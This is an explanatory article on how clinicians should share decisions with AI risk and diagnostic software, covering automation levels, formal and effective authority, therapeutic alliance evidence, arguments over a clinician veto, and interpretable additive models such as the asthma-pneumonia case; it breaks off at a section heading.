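# Clinician authority over AI-supported diagnosis, interpretable risk models and the therapeutic relationship

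## What does it mean for a clinician to decide with AI support?

AI-supported assessment is a diagnostic or risk assessment in which software supplies an estimate or suggestion and a clinician takes part in the decision. The software may mark a shadow on a chest X-ray, rank possible diagnoses, or estimate the probability that a patient will get worse. Doctors, ethicists and engineers disagree about how to divide the work between the software and the clinician. Some argue that the clinician should keep the decision, and that the software should show how much each piece of information adds to its estimate and let the clinician change those amounts. They also argue that opaque or fully automated assessment damages the relationship between patient and clinician.

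In a hypothetical case, a man comes to an emergency department after an overdose. Once he is medically stable, a doctor has to judge how likely he is to harm himself again, and whether to admit him, arrange to see him within days or send him back to his family doctor. The hospital's software analyses his record and displays a 20 percent chance of further self-harm within a year. Tools for such assessments exist, including OxSATS for suicide risk. For *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors at one American health system, using a hypothetical suicide-risk tool as one of four scenarios.

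The 20 percent is a risk estimate, meaning the probability a model assigns to a patient having, now or in the future, a stated condition or outcome. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients who receive that figure will harm themselves again, but the doctor cannot tell from the figure whether this man will be one of them.

A doctor may or may not be able to see how a model reached its estimate. An interpretable model lets a person see how its inputs produce the estimate. The doctor might see that two earlier episodes raised this patient's estimate and that living with his sister lowered it. The amount by which each input raises or lowers the estimate is its contribution, and such models usually add contributions on a logarithmic scale. An opaque model, or black box, reaches its estimate in a way that a person cannot follow. Developers often add a post hoc explanation,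 in which a second method, run afterwards, produces an account of which inputs mattered. That account may misdescribe the model. The contributions in an interpretable model are the calculation itself, so they describe the model accurately even if they are wrong about the patient.

Suppose the doctor finds that one of the two earlier episodes belongs in another patient's file. She deletes it, and the model recalculates a lower figure. This is a modification, as is the bolder step of changing how much weight the model gives a fact. Or suppose the man tells her something the record has no field for, such as that he has spent the week giving away his belongings. She can set the 20 percent aside and admit him. This is an override, which leaves the model and its inputs unchanged.

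She can also do neither and accept the 20 percent figure with the stray episode still in the record, because it looks plausible enough and other patients are waiting. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including when the advice is wrong. Researchers have tested for it in trials with doctors.

### Degrees of automation

Software can enter this man's assessment in at least five ways.

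| Arrangement | What the software does | What the clinician does | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more test result | Shows a percentage beside the history and the blood tests | Weighs it with everything else and decides | No decision |
| Second reader | Shows its estimate after the clinician has recorded her own | Compares the two and thinks again if they differ | Her first assessment stands |
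| Recommendation with sign-off | Proposes a step, such as discharge with follow-up | Approves or rejects it | The step waits |
| Decision with later review | Books the follow-up and closes the case | Checks all cases or a sample afterwards | The software's decision stands |
| AI alone | Settles the case | Has no part in it | The software's decision stands |

The most important difference, shown in the last column, is what happens if no clinician acts. Up to and including sign-off, the software's proposal has no effect on the patient until a clinician acts on it. With later review, it takes effect unless a clinician intervenes, so a shortage of staff lets proposals take effect unchecked instead of holding them back.

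Published schemes divide the range of AI autonomy at different points. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts with tools that have no autonomy, then separates software that only annotates an image from software that recommends a diagnosis or plan for the dentist to approve or reject. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a proposal for how health systems should pay for such software, follows the American Medical Association's billing categories, and its lowest level covers programs that highlight a suspicious area without interpreting it. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) cites ChestLink, a chest X-ray system from the company Oxipit that sits near the automated end of the range. Its reported sensitivity in screening is 99.9 percent, meaning it misses about one abnormal case in a thousand. The article also argues that medicine needs AI teammates more than AI doctors.

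A single autonomy level gives a hospital less information than it seems to. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in clinical care, recommends describing four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets the goals, approves risky steps, overrides the system and remains accountable. This advice also applies to the self-harm case, where two hospitals could buy the same program and both require sign-off. At one, the doctor reads the record before approving, while at the other, staff clear a queue of approvals at the end of the shift, which works much like having no review.

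### Formal and effective authority

The two hospitals differ in decision authority, which can be formal or effective. Formal authority is the legal right to decide the diagnosis or the next step, usually shown by a signature. Effective authority is the practical ability to decide, which requires enough time to look, enough information to judge the estimate, and enough skill to reach a different answer and defend it. One family doctor interviewed by Weir and colleagues was at ease with AI advice because "I'm still the critical processing node". This is accurate as a description of formal authority, but whether the doctor also has effective authority depends on things the doctor may not control, such as how many estimates arrive in an hour.

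*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) describes three obstacles to exercising that autonomy in practice. The doctor may be unable to judge whether a model's output is adequate, because its training data left out patients like this one or because it relies on a correlation too complex to check. She may be unable to work the output into a conversation with the patient. And the institution may make disagreement burdensome. This last obstacle is easy to overlook because redesigning the screen doesn't remove it. For example, a doctor who must write a justification only when she departs from the software has an incentive to agree with it.

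Having formal authority without effective authority can be worse for a clinician than having neither, because she is still blamed for the decisions she signs. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, sorts uses of AI by colour. The yellow zone includes risk alerts and diagnostic suggestions, which call for local validation, mandatory human review and a way to report errors. The red zone includes deployments that shift liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control, as well as autonomous diagnosis and autonomous prescribing.

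Effective authority is hard to measure. A hospital might count how often doctors override the software, but a low count is ambiguous because doctors rarely override either a model that is nearly always right or one they have stopped checking. Cases where the software is wrong are more informative. If a doctor repeats the software's errors as often as she would by accepting its output unchecked, her authority is only formal.

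### The clinician's autonomy and the patient's

Defenders of clinician authority often speak of the physician's autonomy, which is easily confused with the patient's. Funer and Wiesing distinguish the two. A competent patient may refuse a treatment for a poor reason or for none, because it is his own life (mental health law limits this in some emergencies). A doctor has no similar right to decide arbitrarily. She has professional freedom because general rules cannot cover every patient, and that freedom is legitimate only insofar as it serves the patient's health and wishes.

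On this view, a doctor may not simply ignore a model that demonstrably leads to better decisions for her patients. She may, and sometimes must, decline to follow its recommendation in a particular case if she has arguments that it is not the best one for that patient. Her authority is a means to an end, so its value can partly be tested by experiment. Funer and Wiesing accept that if an experiment showed that another arrangement served patients better, this would justify limiting her discretion.

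The patient's autonomy also requires more than the doctor's control over the software. In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose together, based on the evidence and the patient's values. The 20 percent figure doesn't show whether the man would rather be on a ward or at home with his sister, and a doctor could inspect every contribution and correct two of them without asking him which he prefers.

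### How much does the relationship matter?

The therapeutic relationship is the working relationship between patient and clinician, including trust, communication and shared decisions. The therapeutic alliance is the part of it that psychotherapy researchers measure. Most follow the psychologist Edward Bordin, who described it as agreement on goals and tasks, together with a personal bond. Patients typically rate statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on".

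*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), the main synthesis, pooled 295 studies with about 30,000 patients and found a correlation of .278 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy (95 percent confidence interval .256 to .299). Squaring the correlation shows that about 8 percent of the variation in outcome goes along with variation in alliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 of every 100 with a below-average alliance. The association is real and moderate, but alliance is a poor guide to any one person's outcome.

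The correlation between alliance and outcome also varies with when researchers measure the alliance. In the same synthesis, it was about .22 when they measured it in the first five sessions and .30 when they measured it near the end. Estimates for remote therapy differ. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of .275 across 23 samples, most of them in internet-based programmes, while *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024), a meta-analysis limited to video and telephone, found .15 across 34.

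A correlation between alliance and outcome cannot show that a better alliance makes patients better, because patients who are already improving may warm to their therapist. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a bad alliance, so the closest substitute for an experiment is to follow the same patients from session to session. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) did this with 5,350 patients from 17 studies over the first seven sessions. A better-than-usual alliance preceded lower symptoms at the next session, and lower symptoms preceded a better alliance, so influence probably runs both ways. *Therapeutic alliance, motivation for change, and mental distress* raises the possibility that one common alliance questionnaire partly records symptom improvement, which would inflate the link.

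Some findings suggest that the alliance does contribute to outcomes. In the 66 studies from the 2018 synthesis that reported the correlation both with and without adjustment for factors such as severity at intake, adjustment lowered it only from .25 to .22. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. This is hard to explain if the alliance merely reflects how each patient is doing. Even researchers who accept that the alliance affects outcomes disagree about how. According to Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues, in *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents*, it remains controversial whether the alliance acts on outcomes directly or only helps the therapist's techniques to work.

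Most AI-supported diagnosis happens outside psychotherapy, where the evidence on the clinician-patient relationship is thinner but includes randomised trials. Researchers can train some clinicians in communication and compare them with others who don't get the training. Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014), in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, found 13 such trials in conditions like diabetes, asthma and osteoarthritis. The pooled effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which puts the average patient in the intervention groups ahead of about 54 percent of the controls. Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is smaller, at 0.06. But only five trials tested the relationship alone; the other eight added leaflets, coaching or similar extras. Researchers also told the comparison group's clinicians to show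 less empathy in one trial and to act in a controlling manner in another, so part of the pooled difference may reflect worse care than usual in the comparison groups.

*Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) combined 47 studies and found an overall correlation of .24 between patients' trust and their outcomes. The correlation was .57 for satisfaction, .13 for symptoms, and −.02, effectively zero, for objective measures such as blood pressure. Most of the studies appear to have measured trust and outcome at the same time, so here too it is unclear whether trust improves outcomes or better outcomes increase trust.

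These numbers limit the strength of the argument from the therapeutic relationship. If an AI tool lowered a patient's alliance by half a standard deviation, a considerable drop, and the psychotherapy correlation were entirely causal, the expected outcome would worsen by about 0.14 standard deviations. A substantial improvement in diagnosis could outweigh that. None of these meta-analyses examined whether AI tools lower the alliance. Patients may also value being listened to regardless of its effect on clinical outcomes such as blood pressure, and the satisfaction figures suggest that many do.

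### Four claims

The case for clinician authority over an interpretable, adjustable model depends on four claims. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

1. **Visible contributions let clinicians check a model.** The test is whether doctors who see the contributions of a faulty model catch more of its errors than doctors who see only the percentage.
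2. **The power to change contributions makes authority effective.** A doctor who can spot a wrong contribution but only accept or reject the whole estimate has a blunt instrument. The claim would fail if doctors left the controls alone, or used them and still followed the software into its mistakes.
3. **Clinicians with effective authority decide better.** The comparison has to include the model working alone as well as clinicians who merely sign, because a doctor who is free to correct a wrong estimate is equally free to spoil a right one.
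4. **This protects the therapeutic relationship.** Patients would have to experience the difference between a doctor who controls the software and one who passes on its output. For their health to benefit as well, the relationship would have to affect outcomes, and outside psychotherapy the trials put that effect at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

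## Why should the clinician keep the final decision?

Medical associations mostly want AI to assist and doctors to decide. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". In a framework published in August 2026, the American Medical Association insists that doctors remain central to patient care, as reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). Doctors and philosophers have defended this position with arguments from responsibility, facts the model lacks, values and reasons. Each argument justifies some authority for the doctor, though often less than a veto over every estimate.

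### Responsibility

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, made the argument from responsibility in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and electronic records. Their concern, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), is what happens after the diagnosis. The argument runs roughly like this:

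1. Choosing a treatment or a follow-up plan means choosing which risks this patient should run, and no technically correct answer settles that.
2. Someone has to answer for the choice.
3. Only someone who has reasoned about the choice and has a stake in the result can answer for it, and an AI system has no stake.
4. So a clinician should make the choice.

Parsons and Rodman point out that guidelines and trials skew toward the people researchers have studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Departing from the textbook answer is therefore often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation". They also expect accountability to improve decisions. A doctor who must answer for the result weighs her options differently, and if she expects to see the patient again, she considers which choices would preserve the relationship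 if things go badly.

That expectation could be wrong, because fear of blame also pushes doctors toward tests and admissions that protect the doctor more than the patient. In the self-harm case, a doctor who fears an inquiry if the man kills himself may keep him on a ward when he would recover better at his sister's home.

A more serious objection is that doctors may get the responsibility without the control. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may get unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and she may be liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts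 responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who already have little time or attention to spare.

Parsons and Rodman offer part of an answer. They hold that a clinician really owns a decision only when she still reasons about it. A doctor clearing a queue of approvals at the end of a shift doesn't meet that condition, so their argument can't justify her sign-off as it stands, though it gives the hospital a reason to find her more time.

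Being accountable for a decision is also a weaker reason for making it than it seems. Hospitals already answer for laboratory results that no doctor recalculates. A hospital or a developer could likewise investigate, compensate and correct when an automated assessment goes wrong. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American Medical Association set out how different parties should share responsibility for failures of clinical AI. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that doctors are seeking legal protection. Such protection is fair when the doctor could not have caught the mistake, but in those cases her authority was only formal.

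An institution can't easily supply someone who knows the patient, can explain why things went as they did, and will revise the plan next week if needed. This is a good reason to give every patient a named clinician, but a weaker reason to have that clinician approve every risk estimate.

### Facts the model lacks

The second argument is about information:

1. A model's estimate depends only on the inputs it receives.
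2. For some patients, a decisive fact lies outside those inputs.
3. A clinician who examines the patient and talks to him can discover that fact and see why it matters.
4. So the clinician should be able to override the estimate.

On the first premise, Funer and Wiesing write that factors nobody recorded "simply do not exist for the AI". Such factors include a man giving away his belongings over the past week, or a patient mentioning the pills in his kitchen drawer only as the doctor stands up to leave.

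The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with formulas. In the example, an equation gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation, even if it had an excellent record, and nobody would expect its designers to have included a variable for broken legs.

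Meehl nevertheless became the best-known advocate of formulas over clinical judgement. The broken leg is such a good exception because it is rare, easy to verify and almost certain to change the outcome. Most exceptions that clinicians find are less clear-cut, such as a patient who seemed more hopeful that day or a family that looked supportive. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

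A doctor can easily make an accurate model's results worse by overriding it. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a doctor reverses 15 of the 100. She improves on the model only if at least 8 of her reversals correct its mistakes. If she chose at random, she would correct about one or two on average. To do better than the model, she needs to be very good at spotting its errors, which takes more than being a good doctor in general.

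Counting reversals leaves out how bad each mistake is. If missing a repeat attempt is nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission, and admission would prevent the attempt, then admitting a patient is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 10 percent. A doctor who follows that rule will rightly admit many people who would not have made another attempt. But the model's estimate of 20 percent already favours admission under the same rule. Some apparent overrides are disagreements about where to set the threshold, and in those cases the doctor has no information that the model lacks.

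The argument also depends on what information the software receives, which differs between products. A model that uses twelve fields from the record will miss the belongings. A language model that processes the whole conversation might not, although it would still lack the physical examination and anything the man will tell only a person he trusts. The broken-leg case supports letting the doctor override the software because of a specific fact that the doctor can name and check, but it gives little support to overriding on a general impression.

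### Values

A third argument starts from the fact that rankings of treatments contain judgements about what matters:

1. To rank treatments, software needs a standard for comparing outcomes, such as length of life.
2. Patients differ about which outcomes matter most.
3. A fixed and unstated standard imposes somebody else's priorities on the patient.
4. So the ranking should not settle the decision, and the clinician and patient should decide together.

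The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall developed this argument using Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by outcome statistics for disease-free survival (Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship*). In *Computer knows best?* (2019), she warns that if the value judgements in such systems are fixed and covert, medicine may return to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient.

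The same medical facts can support different treatment choices, depending on how a patient values time spent ill. In a hypothetical case, one treatment gives a patient 24 months of life, 12 of them spent ill from side effects, and another gives 18 months, with 2 spent ill. The first ranks higher by length of life, but the second is better for a patient who values a month of illness at less than 0.4 of a good month.

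One objection is that a ranking is only advice, which doctor and patient can discuss before they choose. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, largely accept this. They treat AI as an aid to the doctor, who can look for an alternative with the patient if the top recommendation conflicts with the patient's values. McDougall answers that those values should shape the ranking from the start. Otherwise, a patient who prefers a lower-ranked option has to argue against the top one.

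The other objection is that developers could design the software to use each patient's values. It could ask the patient how she weighs months of illness against months of life, then rank the treatments by her answer. McDougall wants this and calls it value-flexible AI. Her argument is therefore against software that doesn't do this, and she thinks software that does could help doctors and patients decide together.

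Finding out what a patient wants is harder than filling in a number. Many patients have never compared a month of nausea with a month of life and work out what they think by talking it over. They may also change their minds as the illness progresses. Sauerbrei and colleagues consider it unclear how an algorithm could take different people's preferences into account. But a doctor who never asks about them is no better than such an algorithm, and doctors can have fixed and covert values too. This argument establishes the patient's authority, and it establishes the doctor's only if she is better than the available software at finding out what the patient wants.

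### Reasons

Bjerring and Busch think the deeper problem with opaque models is that they leave the doctor unable to explain herself. They begin by conceding a great deal. They assume that AI will become more accurate and more knowledgeable than any doctor, and they infer that doctors will then have a duty to follow it, other things being equal, just as a family doctor defers to a specialist in reading MRI scans. From there they argue:

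1. To make an informed choice, a patient needs to understand why her doctor reaches a diagnosis or recommends a treatment.
2. A doctor who follows an opaque model cannot tell her why the model produced its output.
3. So following the model conflicts with informed, shared decision-making.

Bjerring and Busch give the example of a patient called Mary, to whom a neural network assigns a 92 percent risk of an aggressive breast cancer. The network combines hundreds of variables in a way that no researcher can interpret. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only say that the network is usually right. In a second version, the network ranks surgical removal of both breasts far above the hormonal treatment that Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each, but he can't tell her why the treatment she wants ranks so low. Bjerring and Busch admit that these cases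 are extreme, but they claim more generally that the more opaque medicine becomes, the less patient-centred it can be.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London had already challenged the idea that doctors need such reasons. He notes that experts are traditionally expected to justify a recommendation by citing causes and the principles of their field, but that doctors often can't. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century though they are still uncertain why it works. London concludes that accuracy matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

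Bjerring and Busch reply that doctors know more about such drugs than London's comparison suggests. Even when the mechanism is unknown, a doctor can tell the patient who took part in the trials, how the researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. A neural network, by contrast, might rely on a combination of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

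This reply only partly succeeds. Developers of an opaque model can also report whom they tested it on and how often it was right for women of Mary's age, which is the same kind of information that a drug trial provides. A better distinction is that a patient soon finds out whether a painkiller works for her, whereas Mary may have had the surgery before events confirm or refute the 92 percent risk estimate. Her doctor therefore has a greater need to check the estimate in advance.

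Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque models on different grounds, using a view called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person can be justified in believing a program's output because the program reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow its workings. Evidence of reliability includes validation tests and a record of successful use. But they think that acting on the belief requires further deliberation. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this persuasive but focus on the gap between justified belief and justified action. In the self-harm case, a long record of good calibration may entitle the doctor to believe the 20 percent figure, but she still has to work out whether this man should go home.

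Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) offer the fullest reply to London, in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They accept that the examples of aspirin and lithium defeat the case for banning all opaque models. But they argue that doctors may still have good reason to prefer an interpretable model, even a somewhat less accurate one, because a model's accuracy helps patients only through what people do with its output. Experts often reject algorithmic advice that would improve their decisions, particularly when they have seen the algorithm make a mistake or find it opaque. Doctors could therefore do more good by using a slightly less accurate model sensibly than by ignoring a more accurate one.

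Hatherley and colleagues also question how much less accurate interpretable models are. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that these models can perform about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful, structured variables, as medical data often do. If Rudin is right, London's dilemma hardly arises for many risk scores.

The argument from doctors' reluctance depends on doctors deciding whether to act on the software's output. If the software acted alone, their distrust of opaque models would no longer keep patients from benefiting from it. So the argument is a good reason to build interpretable models for doctors who have the final decision, but it can't show that they should have it.

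### The case against a veto

Danish research on emergency calls can be used to argue both for and against giving the clinician the final decision. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that researchers built to analyse emergency calls in Copenhagen and alert dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, the software recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, and did so faster. In the live randomised trial, dispatchers could ignore the alerts, and those who received them did not identify significantly more arrests than those who didn't.

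Hildt suggests that opacity may have contributed, since the alert came with no reason a dispatcher could assess, but notes that nobody has studied why the dispatchers responded as they did. The software also raised many false alarms, which can send ambulances away from people who need them. An opponent of human vetoes would instead conclude that the software detected cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, and that the dispatchers' freedom to disregard it cancelled the benefit.

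The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors generalised that lesson in *JAMA* in August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than either doctors or doctors using AI in the cognitive parts of medicine. Their case comes down to this:

1. At some tasks AI alone will be consistently more accurate than doctors.
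2. At those tasks, doctors with the power to correct the AI will spoil more right answers than they rescue wrong ones.
3. Patients bear the cost of the spoiled answers.
4. So at those tasks, a doctor's veto harms patients on balance.

The second premise rests on a synthesis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human lowered performance when the AI alone outperformed the human, and on studies of people's distrust of algorithms. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found such distrust, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts. The arithmetic of overrides also supports the premise. If a model gets 98 of 100 decisions right, a doctor who reverses five makes the results worse even if she catches both errors, because the other three decisions were right. As models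 improve, fewer overrides are justified, so a doctor who keeps overriding at the same rate does more and more damage.

This is the strongest case against clinician authority because it rests on Funer and Wiesing's own test, the benefit to patients. Even a conscientious doctor with a good record can worsen average patient outcomes by overruling software that has a better record.

Two of the article's authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that many medical decisions are closely tied to physical procedures. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to a summary of the article by epocrates, a medical reference service.

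In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that the studies mostly measure steps in care, such as asking the right questions or following guidelines, and that better steps don't guarantee healthier patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The trial shows that researchers have to measure patient outcomes, but it tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it can't show how AI would do alone.

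Emanuel and colleagues disagree with Parsons and Rodman mainly about what counts as a right answer. Emanuel and colleagues include prescribing in line with guidelines among the tasks at which AI rivals or outperforms doctors. Parsons and Rodman think good doctors often depart from guidelines for good reasons. A study that scores agreement with guidelines counts every such departure as an error, so it can't show which side is right.

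### What evidence would decide it?

A doctor's veto can change a decision only when doctor and software disagree, so the useful evidence comes from those cases. In a direct test, doctor and software would each produce a plan without access to the other's. When the plans differed and independent reviewers found both acceptable, the patient would be randomly assigned to one. Researchers would follow the patients and compare their health, their experience of care and how well the result matched what they had wanted.

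Such a trial would be large. Suppose that when doctor and software disagree, 20 percent of patients harm themselves again under one's plans and 15 percent under the other's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 900 disagreements in each group. If doctor and software disagree about one patient in ten, researchers would have to enroll about 18,000 people.

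Doctors should also record why they disagree with the model. If overrides based on a checkable fact do well and those based on an impression do badly, hospitals could keep the first kind and restrict the second. The trial would have to exclude the clearest broken-leg cases, because no ethics committee would allow a man to be sent home at random when his doctor has just learned that he has given away everything he owns. The results would therefore understate the value of a veto.

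No trial can settle whether patients are owed a human being who is accountable for the decision. A patient might reasonably want that even if it made his health worse. But a trial could measure how much worse, which neither side can tell him at present.

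## How can a model show what each input contributes?

An input's displayed contribution means different things in different models, and a clinician who misreads it may correct the wrong thing. The simplest models are points scores. CURB-65, a score for patients with pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The doctor adds up the points and looks up how many earlier patients with that total died. She can do the calculation in her head, but it is crude. A 64-year-old gets no point for age, while patients of 65 and 95 both get one, and confusion counts exactly as much as fast breathing. Crude scores can still predict well, and Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that scorecards can match opaque models in many applications if developers optimise them properly.

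Logistic regression replaces whole points with weights that a computer estimates from past patients. It can't simply add percentages, because the total might pass 100 or fall below zero, so it adds on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit. A 10 percent risk means odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is about −2.20. The formula is:

log-odds = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Here b0 is the starting value, each x is an input such as age, and each other b is that input's weight. To turn the total into a probability, the software calculates 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

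This formula's weakness is that every input must have a linear effect. If each year of age adds 0.02, then ten years add 0.2, whether the patient goes from 30 to 40 or from 75 to 85. Rudin writes that she doesn't know of any healthcare model in which a linear effect for age is appropriate.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied a version called GA2M, which also has terms for pairs of inputs:

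log-odds = b0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The term fi(xi) is the contribution of input i, shown as the height of its curve at this patient's value. In a model of deaths from pneumonia, the age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The pair term fij adds to or subtracts from the total for a particular combination of values of inputs i and j. For example, risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer the pair term is highest for the youngest. A single curve for age could not show both patterns. A pair term has two inputs, so developers display it as a coloured grid.

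The explainable boosting machine is a widely used program for fitting such models. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The program cycles repeatedly through the inputs, and for each one it fits a small decision tree to the remaining error. The trees for age add up to the age curve, which looks like a staircase. The program repeats this process on random subsets of the patients, and the spread between the resulting curves gives the error bars. GA2M looks for pairs of inputs only after fitting the single-input curves, and it keeps the pairs that improve prediction. The pneumonia model includes 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.

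The developers also shift each curve so that its average across the training patients is zero. A positive contribution then means that the input raises the patient's predicted risk relative to the average.

In an invented example, a patient with pneumonia is old, has low oxygen and has a history of asthma:

| Input | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.20 | 10% |
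| Age | +0.60 | −1.60 | 17% |
| Low oxygen | +0.90 | −0.70 | 33% |
| Asthma | −0.40 | −1.10 | 25% |

The three contributions sum to +1.10, which triples the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3. Each input's contribution in log-odds is the same whatever the order, but its contribution in percentage points depends on when it is added. Age adds about 7 percentage points if it comes first and more than 9 if it comes last, when it takes the risk from 15 to 25 percent. A screen that shows contributions in percentage points therefore relies on an order, or an average over orders, that the doctor may not know about.

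A doctor reading this table should object to the last row, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

### Why asthma looked protective

The asthma row is based on a real case. In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, one reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

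The researchers were also testing a program that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but told the researchers the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives their explanation. People with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek care earlier. Hospitals then treated them as high-risk patients and often sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model's inputs included asthma but not the intensive care, so the rule linked the lower risk to asthma.

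Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want to keep it, because these patients did die less often. But a hospital using the same accurate forecast to decide whom to admit could send similar patients home, even though the earlier patients survived because hospitals admitted them.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew ways to repair the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment and looked safe for the same reason. They used logistic regression instead, which had the same fault, but as a negative weight that people could see and change.

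Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The asthma term was negative again. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120, which led the researchers to discover that the dataset stored normal heart rates as zero and had no recorded values in that range. The model was also slightly more accurate than the opaque models they tested, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest.

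The case shows that an additive model can expose a dangerous pattern that a good accuracy score conceals, but not how often a busy clinician would spot one. The people reading these curves were researchers looking for problems, and any doctor would question a rule that asthma is protective. The similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain were harder to judge. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained them too, but wanted to investigate further before removing or redrawing the terms. A wrong contribution that looks medically plausible might go unnoticed. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every machine-learning model trained on medical data contains about half a dozen patterns that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. If this one expert's estimate is even roughly right, the asthma term was unusually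 easy to find.

### Contributions from an opaque model

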